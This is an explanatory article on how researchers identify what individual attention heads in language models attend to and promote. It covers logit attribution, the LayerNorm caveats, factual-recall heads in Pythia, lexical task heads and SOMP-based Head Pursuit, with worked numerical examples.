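# Category-specialised attention heads in large language models: how to tell what a head attends to and promotes

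## What an attention head reads and what it writes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Almost all are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer contains small units called attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Some heads raise the scores of words from one area of meaning, such as sports, months or nationalities. Researchers call these "a sports head" or "a months head", and the set of words a head favours is its category. The study of these heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by working out what its parts compute. Most of the work uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

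Whether a label like "sports head" is right depends on some fairly simple linear algebra.

### From text to scores

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. A word's token usually includes the space before the word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is one token with a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Lists of the tokens a head favours therefore contain fragments and near-duplicates as well as whole words.

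An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the text. Each layer has several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. Each head and MLP computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to the stream. The stream's final value at any position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the heads and MLPs added there.

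After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. W_U holds a vector for every token, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is the sum of the components' outputs and a dot product distributes over sums, each logit splits into contributions from individual components, which lets us say which words a single head promotes. Layer normalisation complicates this split, as discussed below.

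### Two circuits in one head

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head does two separable jobs. It determines which earlier positions to take information from and how that information affects its output. "Reads", "attends" and "writes" are the field's usual words for these jobs, and all of them refer to matrix multiplications.

An attention head at position t reads the residual-stream vector x_s at each position s up to and including t. It multiplies x_t by a matrix W_Q to get a query and each x_s by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score of position s is the dot product of the query and the key at s, divided by a constant. Softmax converts the scores into attention weights A(t,s), which are positive and add up to 1 over s. The attention weights depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and Elhage and colleagues call this part of the head the QK circuit.

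What the head adds to the stream at position t is then

output(t) = Σ_s A(t,s) · x_s W_V W_O

where the sum runs over all positions up to t. The matrix W_V compresses each source vector into a short "value" vector, and W_O expands the result back to the width of the stream. Their product W_V W_O is the OV circuit. (Elhage and colleagues write it as W_O W_V, because they treat vectors as columns; the order here follows the later papers, which treat them as rows.)

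The two circuits are independent in an exact sense. One can run a model, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, its logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Once the weights are fixed, the current position no longer affects what the head writes, so a source vector produces the same output at every destination, scaled by the attention weight. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes a small defect in one-layer models. If one head raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at", because what it writes depends only on "keep".

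A head can also write only to a small subspace of the residual stream, because its value vectors often have 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream may have thousands. It influences tens of thousands of logits through perhaps 64 independent directions. The logits of tokens with similar unembedding directions will mostly rise and fall together. This is one reason to expect heads to specialise in categories, and to expect those categories to have imprecise boundaries.

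### From a vector to a list of words

A head's output is a vector in the residual stream. The vector's individual numbers have no meaning on their own, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers use the model's own unembedding to translate the vector into words.

The logit lens takes the whole residual stream after some intermediate layer, applies the final normalisation and W_U as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The method assumes that a direction at an intermediate layer means roughly what it will mean at the end of the network, which tends to hold better in late layers than in early ones.

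Direct logit attribution applies the same step to a single component. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, give the version for attention heads, which, apart from normalisation, is

contribution to the logits = output(t) · W_U = Σ_s A(t,s) · x_s W_V W_O W_U

This gives each vocabulary token a score. A head promotes the tokens with high scores and suppresses those with low ones. The right-hand side is a sum over source positions, so Chughtai and colleagues also split it by source to show how much of a token's score came through the head from each earlier word.

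Suppose a model has three dimensions and a vocabulary of six tokens, and a head writes the vector (2, 0.5, 0). If the first token's unembedding vector is (1, 0, 0), its logit is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. The same dot product with each of the other five unembedding vectors gives the remaining logits.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | Logit minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | +1.0 |
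| football | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 1.85 | +0.85 |
| beer | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| German | (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −1.0 |

The last column matters because softmax responds only to differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged. This head adds 0.5 to the logit for "French" but 1.0 to the average token's logit, so it makes "French" less likely relative to the average token. Subtracting the mean over the vocabulary removes the part of the output that has no effect on the probabilities, and the sign of each number then shows whether the head raises or lowers a token relative to the average. Chughtai and colleagues therefore define a component's contribution to an answer in terms of the mean-centred logit.

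Tennis and football have the highest logits, followed by beer, which stays above the average after centring. Most people would call this a sports head because of the top two words. Beer's unembedding vector has a large first component, as do those of the two sports, and the head writes strongly along that direction. The direction may represent something broader than sport, such as leisure or a visit to a stadium. It is also possible that beer lies near the sports words in this model and the head promotes it only as a side effect. The six logits are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

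The head could have kept beer off the list by writing (2, 0.5, −2), so the geometry does not force beer onto it. Tennis and football would have kept their scores, while beer would have fallen to 0.4, just under the new mean of 0.5. That output would also have heavily penalised "the". A real head can make such a correction only if the narrow subspace it writes to contains the necessary direction.

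Splitting the same output by source token shows how much each token contributed, which the total alone does not. Suppose the head gives three quarters of its attention to an athlete's name, for which the OV circuit yields (2, 0, 0), and one quarter to the word "sport", for which it yields (2, 2, 0). The weighted parts are (1.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which add up to the output above. Of the 2.0 for tennis, 1.5 came from the name and 0.5 from "sport", and all 0.5 for "French" came from "sport".

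"Came from the name" is a loose description. By the middle of a network, the vector at each position holds much more than the token there, because earlier layers have added to it. Chughtai and colleagues consider the split sensible for the short prompts they use but warn that it may mislead in longer texts, where models move information around and store it on intermediate tokens.

### What layer normalisation changes

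Transformers rescale the residual stream each time a component reads from it, and once more before the unembedding. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. (RMSNorm, a common alternative, leaves out the subtraction.) Everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant, so researchers can fold it into the neighbouring matrices. The division cannot be folded in, because σ depends on the whole stream, including what every earlier component has added.

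The standard way round this is to record σ during the actual run and treat it as a constant. Direct logit attribution then divides the head's contribution by that number. If σ is 4, tennis gets 0.5 and football about 0.46, and the order of the tokens stays the same. But had the head been absent, σ would have been different too, and the contributions of all the other components would have changed size with it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare the approximation with the true direct effect, which they get by subtracting the head's output c from the final stream r and normalising afresh:

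direct effect = LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U

Researchers computed the estimated and true effects of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. They also made a version of the model without LayerNorm by replacing σ with a fixed average one block at a time, fine-tuning throughout. In that version the gap was 0%, as it must be when every step is linear. A control model that kept LayerNorm but had the same amount of fine-tuning had a gap of 58%, so the fine-tuning did not close the gap.

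An error of about half sounds fatal, but it does more damage to some uses of the method than to others. Write σ′ for the standard deviation of the stream without the head. With the linear parts folded away, a little algebra gives

direct effect − attribution = (1/σ − 1/σ′) · (r − c) W_U

The right-hand side contains the logits of everything in the model except this head, multiplied by a single number. If removing the head would shrink the stream, that number is negative, and the attribution overstates how much the head helps tokens that the rest of the model already favours. The discrepancy therefore concerns how the head's presence rescales the other components and has little to do with the direction in which the head writes. The attribution is arguably the better guide of the two for naming a category. The figure from Baroni and colleagues is a serious reason for caution about claims that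 a head matters a given amount to an answer, or that one head matters more than another. However, that figure is an average over all heads and does not give the error for a specialised head when its contribution is large.

Direct logit attribution also omits, by design, any effect a head has through later layers. In their two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token. This head matters because its output feeds into the keys of certain second-layer heads, called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. A list of the words that the first-layer head promotes directly would not reveal this role. Attribution can also overstate a head's effect, because a later component may erase what the head wrote.

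### Three meanings of "a sports head"

The phrase "a sports head" can mean three different things. It can mean that the head attends to sports words, which is a claim about the QK circuit. It can mean that the head promotes sports words whatever it attends to. Or it can mean that the head maps an athlete to a sport, so that a tennis player's name promotes "tennis" and a footballer's name promotes "football". The second and third claims are both about the OV circuit, but the head's output is nearly constant in the second and depends on the token the head attends to in the third.

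Three invented heads show how far these can come apart.

| Head | Attends mostly to | Promotes, given "Federer" | Promotes, given "Messi" | Promotes, given "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | names of athletes | Swiss | Argentine | French |
| B | no fixed kind of word | tennis, football | tennis, football | tennis, football |
| C | no fixed kind of word | tennis | football | nothing in particular |

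Anyone who looked only at attention weights would call head A a sports head, but it writes nationality. Heads B and C are easier to confuse. If a researcher averages their outputs over many sentences about tennis players and footballers, both show "tennis" and "football" at the top, and the averages may be indistinguishable. To tell the two heads apart, the researcher has to change the source and check whether the output changes with it. The difference matters because head C passes on a fact about a particular person, while head B could at most signal to the rest of the model that some sport is due. Real models seem to contain heads close to both descriptions, since Chughtai and colleagues distinguish heads in Pythia-2.8b that extract the particular subject's attribute from heads that raise many candidate answers alike.

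More than one of the claims can be true of a single head, and a claim may be true only in certain contexts. Researchers call a head polysemantic when it has several unrelated roles, such as promoting sports words in one kind of text and closing brackets in another. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, looked for 20 predefined operations in six models and found that heads often carry out several, with more per head in the smaller models.

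An accurate account of what a head writes does not show whether the model uses it. Researchers usually test this by ablation. They set the head's output to zero or replace it with an average, then see whether the model gets worse at the task that the label names. This test needs a control, so Elhelo and Geva also remove the same number of randomly chosen heads and compare the loss in performance. In their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish ablation from activation patching, which replaces an activation with a substitute, such as one recorded on a different input. Patching can separate head B from head C directly. If the researcher inserts the output that each head gave for a footballer while the model reads about a tennis player, only head C's contribution should change.

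## Reading a head's category from its outputs on prompts

The most direct way to find a head's category is to run the model on prompts, project the head's output at the last position onto the vocabulary, and name what the top tokens have in common. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents this projection as a general tool for reading whole residual streams, single heads and learned features.

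In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) projected the outputs of GPT-2 Medium's attention heads onto the vocabulary, using 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". They compared vectors by counting how many of their top 50 tokens they shared. When they projected a head's output before the matrix W_O, its top tokens were unrelated to those of the attention layer as a whole. After W_O, the overlap grew with depth, then dropped a little in the last layers. Only the few heads with the largest outputs shared top tokens with the layer's combined output, so a head can have a readable list of top tokens and still contribute very little. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two heads with the largest outputs in one layer decoded to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". The logit lens probability of "Tokyo" rose from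 under 1% before that layer's attention block to 25% after it.

### Factual recall in Pythia-2.8b

Chughtai and colleagues applied the same idea to a controlled set of prompts. Each prompt joins a subject to a relation, as in "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and has one correct answer. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering 10 relations such as an athlete's sport, a country's capital and a food's main nutrient, with 6 to 15 subjects for each. They kept a prompt only if the correct answer was among Pythia-2.8b's ten highest logits. The set is small because few facts met two other conditions. The first token had to identify the answer, which ruled out synonyms like "football" and "soccer", and the model had to be unable to copy the answer from the subject, as it could with the city of the Sydney Opera House.

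The researchers also needed wrong answers, because a head that raises "Italy" after the Colosseum prompt might be promoting either things connected with the Colosseum or countries. For each prompt, they compiled a list of other facts about the subject (Rome, ruins) and a list of other possible answers to the question (Greece, Egypt). GPT-4 drafted the lists and the researchers filtered them.

They then split each head's contribution to the correct answer by source token and averaged it over all the prompts for a relation. The ratio that decides a head's type is

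ratio = average contribution from the subject's tokens / average contribution from the relation's tokens

A head with a ratio above 10 is a subject head for that relation. If the inverse ratio is above 10, it is a relation head, and a head between the two limits is a mixed head. Chughtai and colleagues call the boundary "somewhat arbitrary" and the edge of the mixed class fuzzy. Heads with ratios of 9 and 11 would get different names despite behaving almost identically. The definition does not use attention weights, though they are mostly consistent with it.

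Among the ten strongest heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed. The mix varied considerably by relation. The top ten contained two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads for "plays the sport of", but four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads for "is in the country of". Excluding some components that suppress the answer, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLP layers 30%. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the model adds up several weak and partly independent sources of evidence. In their ablations, removing any one of these four groups of components made the model's predictions worse.

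One way to see what a subject head can extract is to apply its OV circuit directly to the vector at the subject's last token, as if the head gave that token all its attention. The table shows some results for three heads, where L16H20 means head 20 in layer 16. A dash means that no interpretable token got a probability above 1%.

| Subject | L16H20 | L22H17 | L17H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA | basketball, NBA | USA, American, Chicago |
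| David Beckham | soccer, FIFA, MLS | – | London, UK, England |
| Roger Federer | singles, ATP, tennis | court, final, serve | Switzerland, Swiss, global |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, Britain, London |
| The Colosseum | – | – | Italy, Rome, Roman |

L16H20 looks like a true sports head that passes on a fact about a particular person. Chughtai and colleagues describe L22H17 as extracting only basketball. The Federer row suggests that description is slightly too narrow, since "court" and "serve" are tennis words too.

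### Misfiring

The answers in that table don't depend on what the prompt asks. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still significantly promotes "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring.

This happens because the subject comes before the relation and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Jordan" is the same whichever question follows. By that point, earlier MLP layers have added many of the model's facts about Jordan, and a sports head's OV circuit extracts the sport. The question can change only how much the head attends to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads whose attention changes in this way, all in cases involving country attributes. For example, L17H2 attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

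Traces of misfiring are visible in the model's final ranking. After "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the top token is "football", but "quarterback" is fifth. After the prompt for the Eiffel Tower's country, "France" is first and "Paris" is third. These lower-ranked tokens do little harm when the top token has a large lead, because softmax then gives it almost all the probability. They are useful for naming heads, because if a head produces sports in answer to a question about countries, its category comes from the head and not just from the question.

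### Two sources in one head

L23H22 is a mixed head, as its contributions show when split by source. The table lists the strongest ones on three country prompts, leaving out repeated spellings of the same word.

| Subject | From the subject | From the relation | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum | Italy 0.96, Italian 0.95 | Italy 0.30, Italian 0.23 | Italy 1.26, Italian 1.18 |
| The Eiffel Tower | French 1.23, France 1.18 | France 0.42, Paris 0.35 | France 1.59, French 1.53 |
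| The Taj Mahal | India 0.86, Indian 0.73 | India 0.25, Pakistan 0.22 | India 1.11, Pakistan 0.91 |

Most of the signal comes from the subject. For the Eiffel Tower, though, the subject alone would rank "French" first, and the contribution from "is in the country of" moves "France" ahead of it.

The middle column shows that the head gets France from the words "is in the country of", even though they have nothing to do with France in particular. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the subject onto the relation's tokens, so they blocked attention from the earlier relation words to the subject. For the Colosseum, the correct answer then fell from first to sixteenth among the tokens the head drew from the relation. France and India stayed first in the other two prompts, so this copying cannot be the whole explanation.

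The effect was clearer in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One relation head, L26H6, produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When attention from the relation to the subject was blocked, the head produced the same set of sports for every player. So even in short prompts, the split by source can attribute a head's output to the wrong words. The three types also appeared in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more elaborate mechanisms than those they found in Pythia-2.8b.

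### From top tokens to a label

A head's type is unrelated to its subject matter. To find the subject matter of nine important heads, Chughtai and colleagues ran Pythia-2.8b on 10,000 randomly chosen CounterFact prompts. For each head, they ranked the vocabulary by the highest attribution each token received on any prompt, then read the top 500 tokens and wrote down by hand the categories they saw.

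The list for L23H22 begins with Chinese, China, Greek, Japanese, Japan and Beijing, and later includes Latino, Quebec and Finnish. The researchers labelled the head "countries, languages, ethnicity", which fits all of the 50 published tokens except a few fragments of Chinese names.

L17H2 is also fairly coherent, but its label, "international relations, politics", is more debatable. Its list starts with France, French, Paris, European and international. About ten of the fifty tokens relate to France or French, including "monsieur" and "Jacques", and another half dozen are forms of "translate" or "global". The way it treats Jordan and the Colosseum suggests simply calling it a countries head. The remaining 450 tokens may be more political. CounterFact may also contain many prompts about French people and places, in which case the lean towards France comes from the dataset. Several other heads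 in the study gave much more miscellaneous lists than these two.

### Heads that decode to the name of the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used the same projection to find out why a model can do a task when prompted one way but fail when prompted another. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked the results on other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, 13 models in all. The 17 tasks include translating a word into French, naming an athlete's sport and giving a country's capital. Some prompts state the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while others only give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:").

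On these prompts, some heads decoded to a word for the task instead of the answer. When the prompt contained pairs such as "poverty: pauvreté" and a new word to translate, heads L14H24 and L24H3 decoded to "French", although the language's name was not in the prompt. For "The sport Roberto Clemente plays is", L29H31 decoded to "sports", "sport" and "play", but the answer is "baseball". Yang and colleagues call these heads "lexical task heads" and those that decode to the answer "retrieval heads".

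Some of the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b seem similar to these. On the prompt "England has the capital city of", the strongest relation head's top tokens are forms of "city", and "London" ranks only eighth. Chughtai and colleagues interpreted such heads as raising many candidate answers at once, but a head that promotes "city" could just as well be marking the kind of answer the prompt requires.

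A head counts as a lexical task head for a prompt if at least one of its ten top tokens is on a list of words describing the task. It counts as one for a whole style of prompting if it meets this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. This threshold is low, since a head can qualify while decoding to something unrelated on nine prompts out of ten. But it is far above the chance rate. If the top ten were random draws from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a list of 20 words would produce a match on roughly one prompt in 640. The word lists are subjective, so Yang and colleagues repeated the search with lists from three commercial language models and found comparable heads.

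On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt stated the task or only gave examples. To test whether those heads matter, Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over many prompts for a task, which removes most of the information specific to any single answer. They then inserted the average into bare prompts such as "Japan:", on which the model had failed. This recovered between 10% and 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads.

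Strengthening the lexical task heads made more retrieval heads decode to the correct answer, and those heads raised that answer's logit further. So the word "city" in a head's output seems to work mainly as a signal to later heads.

The inserted outputs were often stronger than anything the model produces by itself. In one programming example, the model still wrote JavaScript when the outputs of the "Python" heads were inserted at normal strength. It wrote Python at six times that strength and only repeated the word "Python" at ten times. The experiments show that these outputs carry information about the task and that later components can use it, but they are weaker evidence of how much the heads contribute in ordinary use.

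### How the prompts shape the category

L29H31 looks like a sports head on prompts about athletes, but its output changes with the subject. On "The currency of Algeria is the", it decodes to "currency" and "money". On a list of countries and capitals it gives "travel" and "tourist", and on prompts about musicians it gives "piano" and "music". L16H25 gives "cities", "companies" or "countries", depending on the task. For heads like these, the choice of prompts practically determines the category, so the label "sports head" would reflect the dataset.

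Testing a head on a broad set of prompts can reveal roles that a narrow set would miss. The Pythia study uses 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, but these are short factual statements, so they would not show whether a head has a different role in fiction or source code.

Recent work gives qualified support to the idea that heads specialise by relation. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that one group of heads matters most for recalling the language of a book and a different group for classifying animals. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how far a relation's features concentrate in individual heads depends on how specific the relation is, as estimated from the range of its possible answers. Results for capitals and sports may therefore not generalise well to other kinds of relation.

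*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) is more sceptical. It looks for the heads through which a distracting fact in the prompt influences the model's answer. Searches using different relations return different top heads, but the sets keep including a common component. The paper describes the heads found for a relation r as

C_r ≈ G + F_fam(r) + S_r + ε

where G is the general component that follows the context, F_fam(r) belongs to the relation's wider semantic family, S_r is specific to the relation, and ε covers quirks of the prompt template and the search. If something similar holds for factual recall, a search with sports prompts will return some heads that are specific to sport and others that would have turned up anyway. These heads respond to distractors, though, so the result may not carry over.

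Wording has a smaller effect. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) re-tested heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer when the prompt contains a false one. The heads still supported the same answer when the premise changed, though the strength varied. Boosting their attention still increased factual recall when the sentence structure changed, but the effect was weaker.

### Extreme scores and common words

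When tokens are ranked by their maximum attribution, a single prompt can put a token on the list. If a head gives "France" an attribution of 0.5 on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and "beer" 0.6 on the remaining one, "beer" ranks above "France". A topic that many prompts cover also has more chances to produce an extreme score, which could partly explain the French lean in L17H2.

The maximum is still useful for heads that respond to only a few prompts. L16H20 writes sports words strongly when the subject is an athlete and very little otherwise, so averaging over thousands of prompts about other things would hide its category. But neither the maximum nor the average shows whether a head maps each athlete to a sport or promotes every sport equally. Counting the share of prompts on which each token reaches the top ten would reduce the effect of a single outlying score and make a constant output easier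 to spot.

Chughtai and colleagues also note that heads with several roles generally write common attributes as longer vectors (with a larger norm) than rare ones. They concentrated on sports and countries partly for this reason, and the signal from single heads was often weaker for less common kinds of word. The known categories may therefore be skewed towards those that are easy to detect.

The unembedding can add a bias of its own. A token's logit from a head's output is

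logit = |output| × |unembedding vector| × cos(angle between them)

so of two tokens at the same angle below 90 degrees, the one with the longer unembedding vector ranks higher. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the mean unembedding vector from each token's vector and scaling the results to equal length. In its tests, the scaling reduced the weight of less interpretable tokens. That probably makes for a cleaner label, but the model itself uses the unscaled vectors. A ranking with equal lengths shows which words the head's output points towards, and the original ranking shows which logits it changes most.

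### What the top tokens can miss

Some heads matter because of the words they suppress. In GPT-2 Small, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Katz and Belinkov show that a head in layer 10 ranks "Mary" last in the whole vocabulary, which a reader would miss by looking only at the head's top-ranked words.

The outputs of other heads don't decode to anything recognisable. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the top five heads on each image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. Most decoded to words related to the answer, but certain influential heads did not. The projection may be the cause. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the logit lens's failure at middle layers as well documented. One explanation is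 that those layers represent information in a rotated version of the final layer's space. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map and an offset for each layer.

A learned map may produce sensible words because of its own training rather than the head's output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) guards against this by letting the map only rescale and shift each dimension separately. The paper argues that function vectors, which are built from head outputs and inserted into a model to make it perform a task, can steer the model in ways the logit lens does not reveal. Yang and colleagues found that their lexical task heads were largely separate from the heads that produce function vectors. They accept that their method may miss task representations that do not project onto readable words. A head with no visible category may therefore still have an important role.

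The opposite error is to credit a head with words that never reach the output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Rager et al., 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer transformer, where certain later heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. One proposed reason is that the residual stream has limited room, so components clear directions that are no longer needed.

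Suppose an early head raises the logit for "tennis" by 2.0, and a later head reads that output and writes back its negative at 90% strength. Attribution gives the first head +2.0 and the second −1.8, which correctly sum to the 0.2 that reaches the final logit. Labels based on these values would still be wrong. The first head would look like a strong promoter of tennis and the second like a suppressor of it, when the second would cancel most of what the first wrote for any token. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* reports this pattern as a negative correlation between the early head's attribution and the part of the later heads' attribution that depends on the early head's output.

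Chughtai and colleagues cite this work as a limit on their own method, though results from a four-layer model do not show how common erasure is in a model the size of Pythia-2.8b. Few later components could erase the output of a head in the last few layers, so its top tokens are the most reliable evidence of what it promotes in the final logits. For a head in the middle of the network, such as L17H2, a readable list of countries is good evidence of what the head writes but much weaker evidence of how much of that output reaches the final logits.

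## Finding the few words that explain a head's outputs across many prompts

Projecting a head's output one prompt at a time tends to give lists full of near-duplicates, and a ranking by maximum score can depend on a single odd prompt. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for a few vocabulary directions that together reconstruct a head's outputs over a whole dataset. It uses Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), a 2006 signal-processing algorithm for describing many related signals with the same few components. Here the components are unembedding vectors, so each one corresponds to a token.

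### Choosing one word at a time

Stack the head's outputs on n prompts as the rows of a matrix H. Let D be a matrix with one row for each vocabulary token, containing that token's unembedding vector. The aim is

H ≈ W D

where W has a coefficient for each prompt and token, and all but a few of its columns are zero. Every prompt has to use the same few tokens, but it can use them in different amounts.

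Nobody can test every set of tokens, since Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of five. SOMP adds one token at a time and keeps track of the remainder E, the part of the outputs that the chosen tokens do not yet explain. At the start, E is the whole of H. Each round has four steps:

1. For every token j, take the dot product of its vector d_j with each row e_i of the remainder, and add up the absolute values: score(j) = Σ_i |e_i · d_j|.
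2. Add the token with the highest score to the chosen set.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen tokens by least squares, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to H.
4. Subtract that sum from H to get the new remainder.

Suppose a head writes (4, 1) on one prompt and (4, −1) on another, and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Direction | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 |
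|---|---|---|---|
| October | (1, 0) | 8 | 0 |
| Oct | (0.96, 0.28) | 7.68 | 0.56 |
| July | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

In round 1, October scores 4 + 4 = 8 and Oct scores 4.12 + 3.56 = 7.68. SOMP picks October and gives it a coefficient of 4 on both prompts, leaving remainders of (0, 1) and (0, −1). Oct points in almost the same direction as October, so it loses nearly all its score once October's contribution is removed. SOMP picks July next, even though July had the lowest score in round 1.

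July's coefficient is +1 on one prompt and −1 on the other, so the head raises July's logit on the first and lowers it on the second. SOMP can therefore select a word that the head does not always promote.

The coefficients can mislead when two chosen words have nearly parallel vectors. If July were missing from this vocabulary, SOMP would have to pick Oct in round 2. The refit would then give Oct coefficients of about +3.6 and −3.6, and change October's from 4 on both prompts to about 0.6 and 7.4. Yet the head's logit for Oct is 4.12 on one prompt and 3.56 on the other, so the head promotes Oct both times. To tell whether a head promotes a selected word, it is safer to check the word's logit on each prompt than the sign of its coefficient.

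### How this relates to the logit lens

With a single prompt, H has one row h, and the remainder in round 1 is h itself. Apart from layer normalisation, the dot product h · d_j is then the logit that the head's output gives token j. Basile and colleagues therefore describe the logit lens as one step of matching pursuit on one example. SOMP extends it to many examples and several directions, each of which must explain something the earlier ones did not.

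The match is exact only up to sign, because SOMP takes absolute values. This helps find words that a head suppresses, such as "Mary" in the earlier GPT-2 example, but the list of selected words doesn't show which tokens are promoted and which are suppressed.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in a related method for vision-language models, applied to whole hidden states rather than single heads. The method allows only non-negative coefficients and stops when no unselected word has a positive dot product with the remainder. On the output (4, −1), it would return October and then stop. It also scales every vocabulary direction to length one. SOMP, as Basile and colleagues write it, uses the raw unembedding vectors, so tokens with long vectors have an advantage in step 1, as they do in an ordinary logit-lens ranking.

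### Four heads in Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues ran SOMP on Mistral-7B with questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For comparison, they aggregated the logit lens over the same kind of data by storing the five tokens with the highest logits for each question, then taking the five that occurred most often across questions. The table uses their labels.

| Head and label | SOMP | Aggregated logit lens |
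|---|---|---|
| L18H27, "politics" | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| L24H20, "nationality" | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| L25H14, "months" | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| L30H28, "numbers" | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

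The repeated entries are presumably different tokens that look the same in print, such as a word with and without a leading space. Basile and colleagues call the logit-lens lists noisier and highly redundant, which is clearly true for the nationality and numbers heads. Four of the five tokens for L24H20 are forms of "America", and SOMP uses only one of them.

A tidier list can be less accurate. L25H14 does seem to promote "Sunday" and "breakfast", since both were among the tokens that most often reached its top five. "Times and dates" might therefore describe the head better than "months".

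The politics head has the most doubtful label of the four. Its logit-lens list alone would suggest a pandemic head, and SOMP also chooses COVID first. Removing that direction probably removes much of what "vaccine" and "pandemic" would have explained, so the other four words can be a Soviet entry and three American politicians. COVID thus represents a whole cluster of words, but the list gives it no more weight than "Clinton". Reporting how much each word adds to the reconstruction would help, because COVID alone may account for more of this head's output than the other four words together.

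TriviaQA is older than Covid, so none of its questions can be about the disease, and L18H27 cannot be supplying "COVID" as an answer. The head may write a broader direction, such as public affairs, that happens to lie close to the vectors for COVID and Biden in this model. The words would then roughly describe that direction rather than list specific topics the head stores information about.

A set of five months also doesn't show whether the head promotes all of them together or only the one that suits the prompt, the same ambiguity as with the invented sports heads B and C. For example, if two months have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), one head might write (3, 3) on every prompt, while another might write (3, 0) on one prompt and (0, 3) on the next. SOMP returns the same two words for both heads, and only the coefficients on individual prompts distinguish them.

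Basile and colleagues present the four heads as examples from about a thousand in the model. The table is good evidence that heads with coherent word lists exist in Mistral-7B, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### Scoring heads against a list of words

The same procedure can search for heads that match a given concept. Basile and colleagues take a list of words for the concept, such as the names of countries, and keep only the rows of D that belong to those words. They then run SOMP on each head, typically for 50 rounds, and score the head by the fraction of the variance in its outputs that the reconstruction from those rows explains. When they reversed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores for countries, the model's performance fell more on questions whose answer is a country than on other questions.

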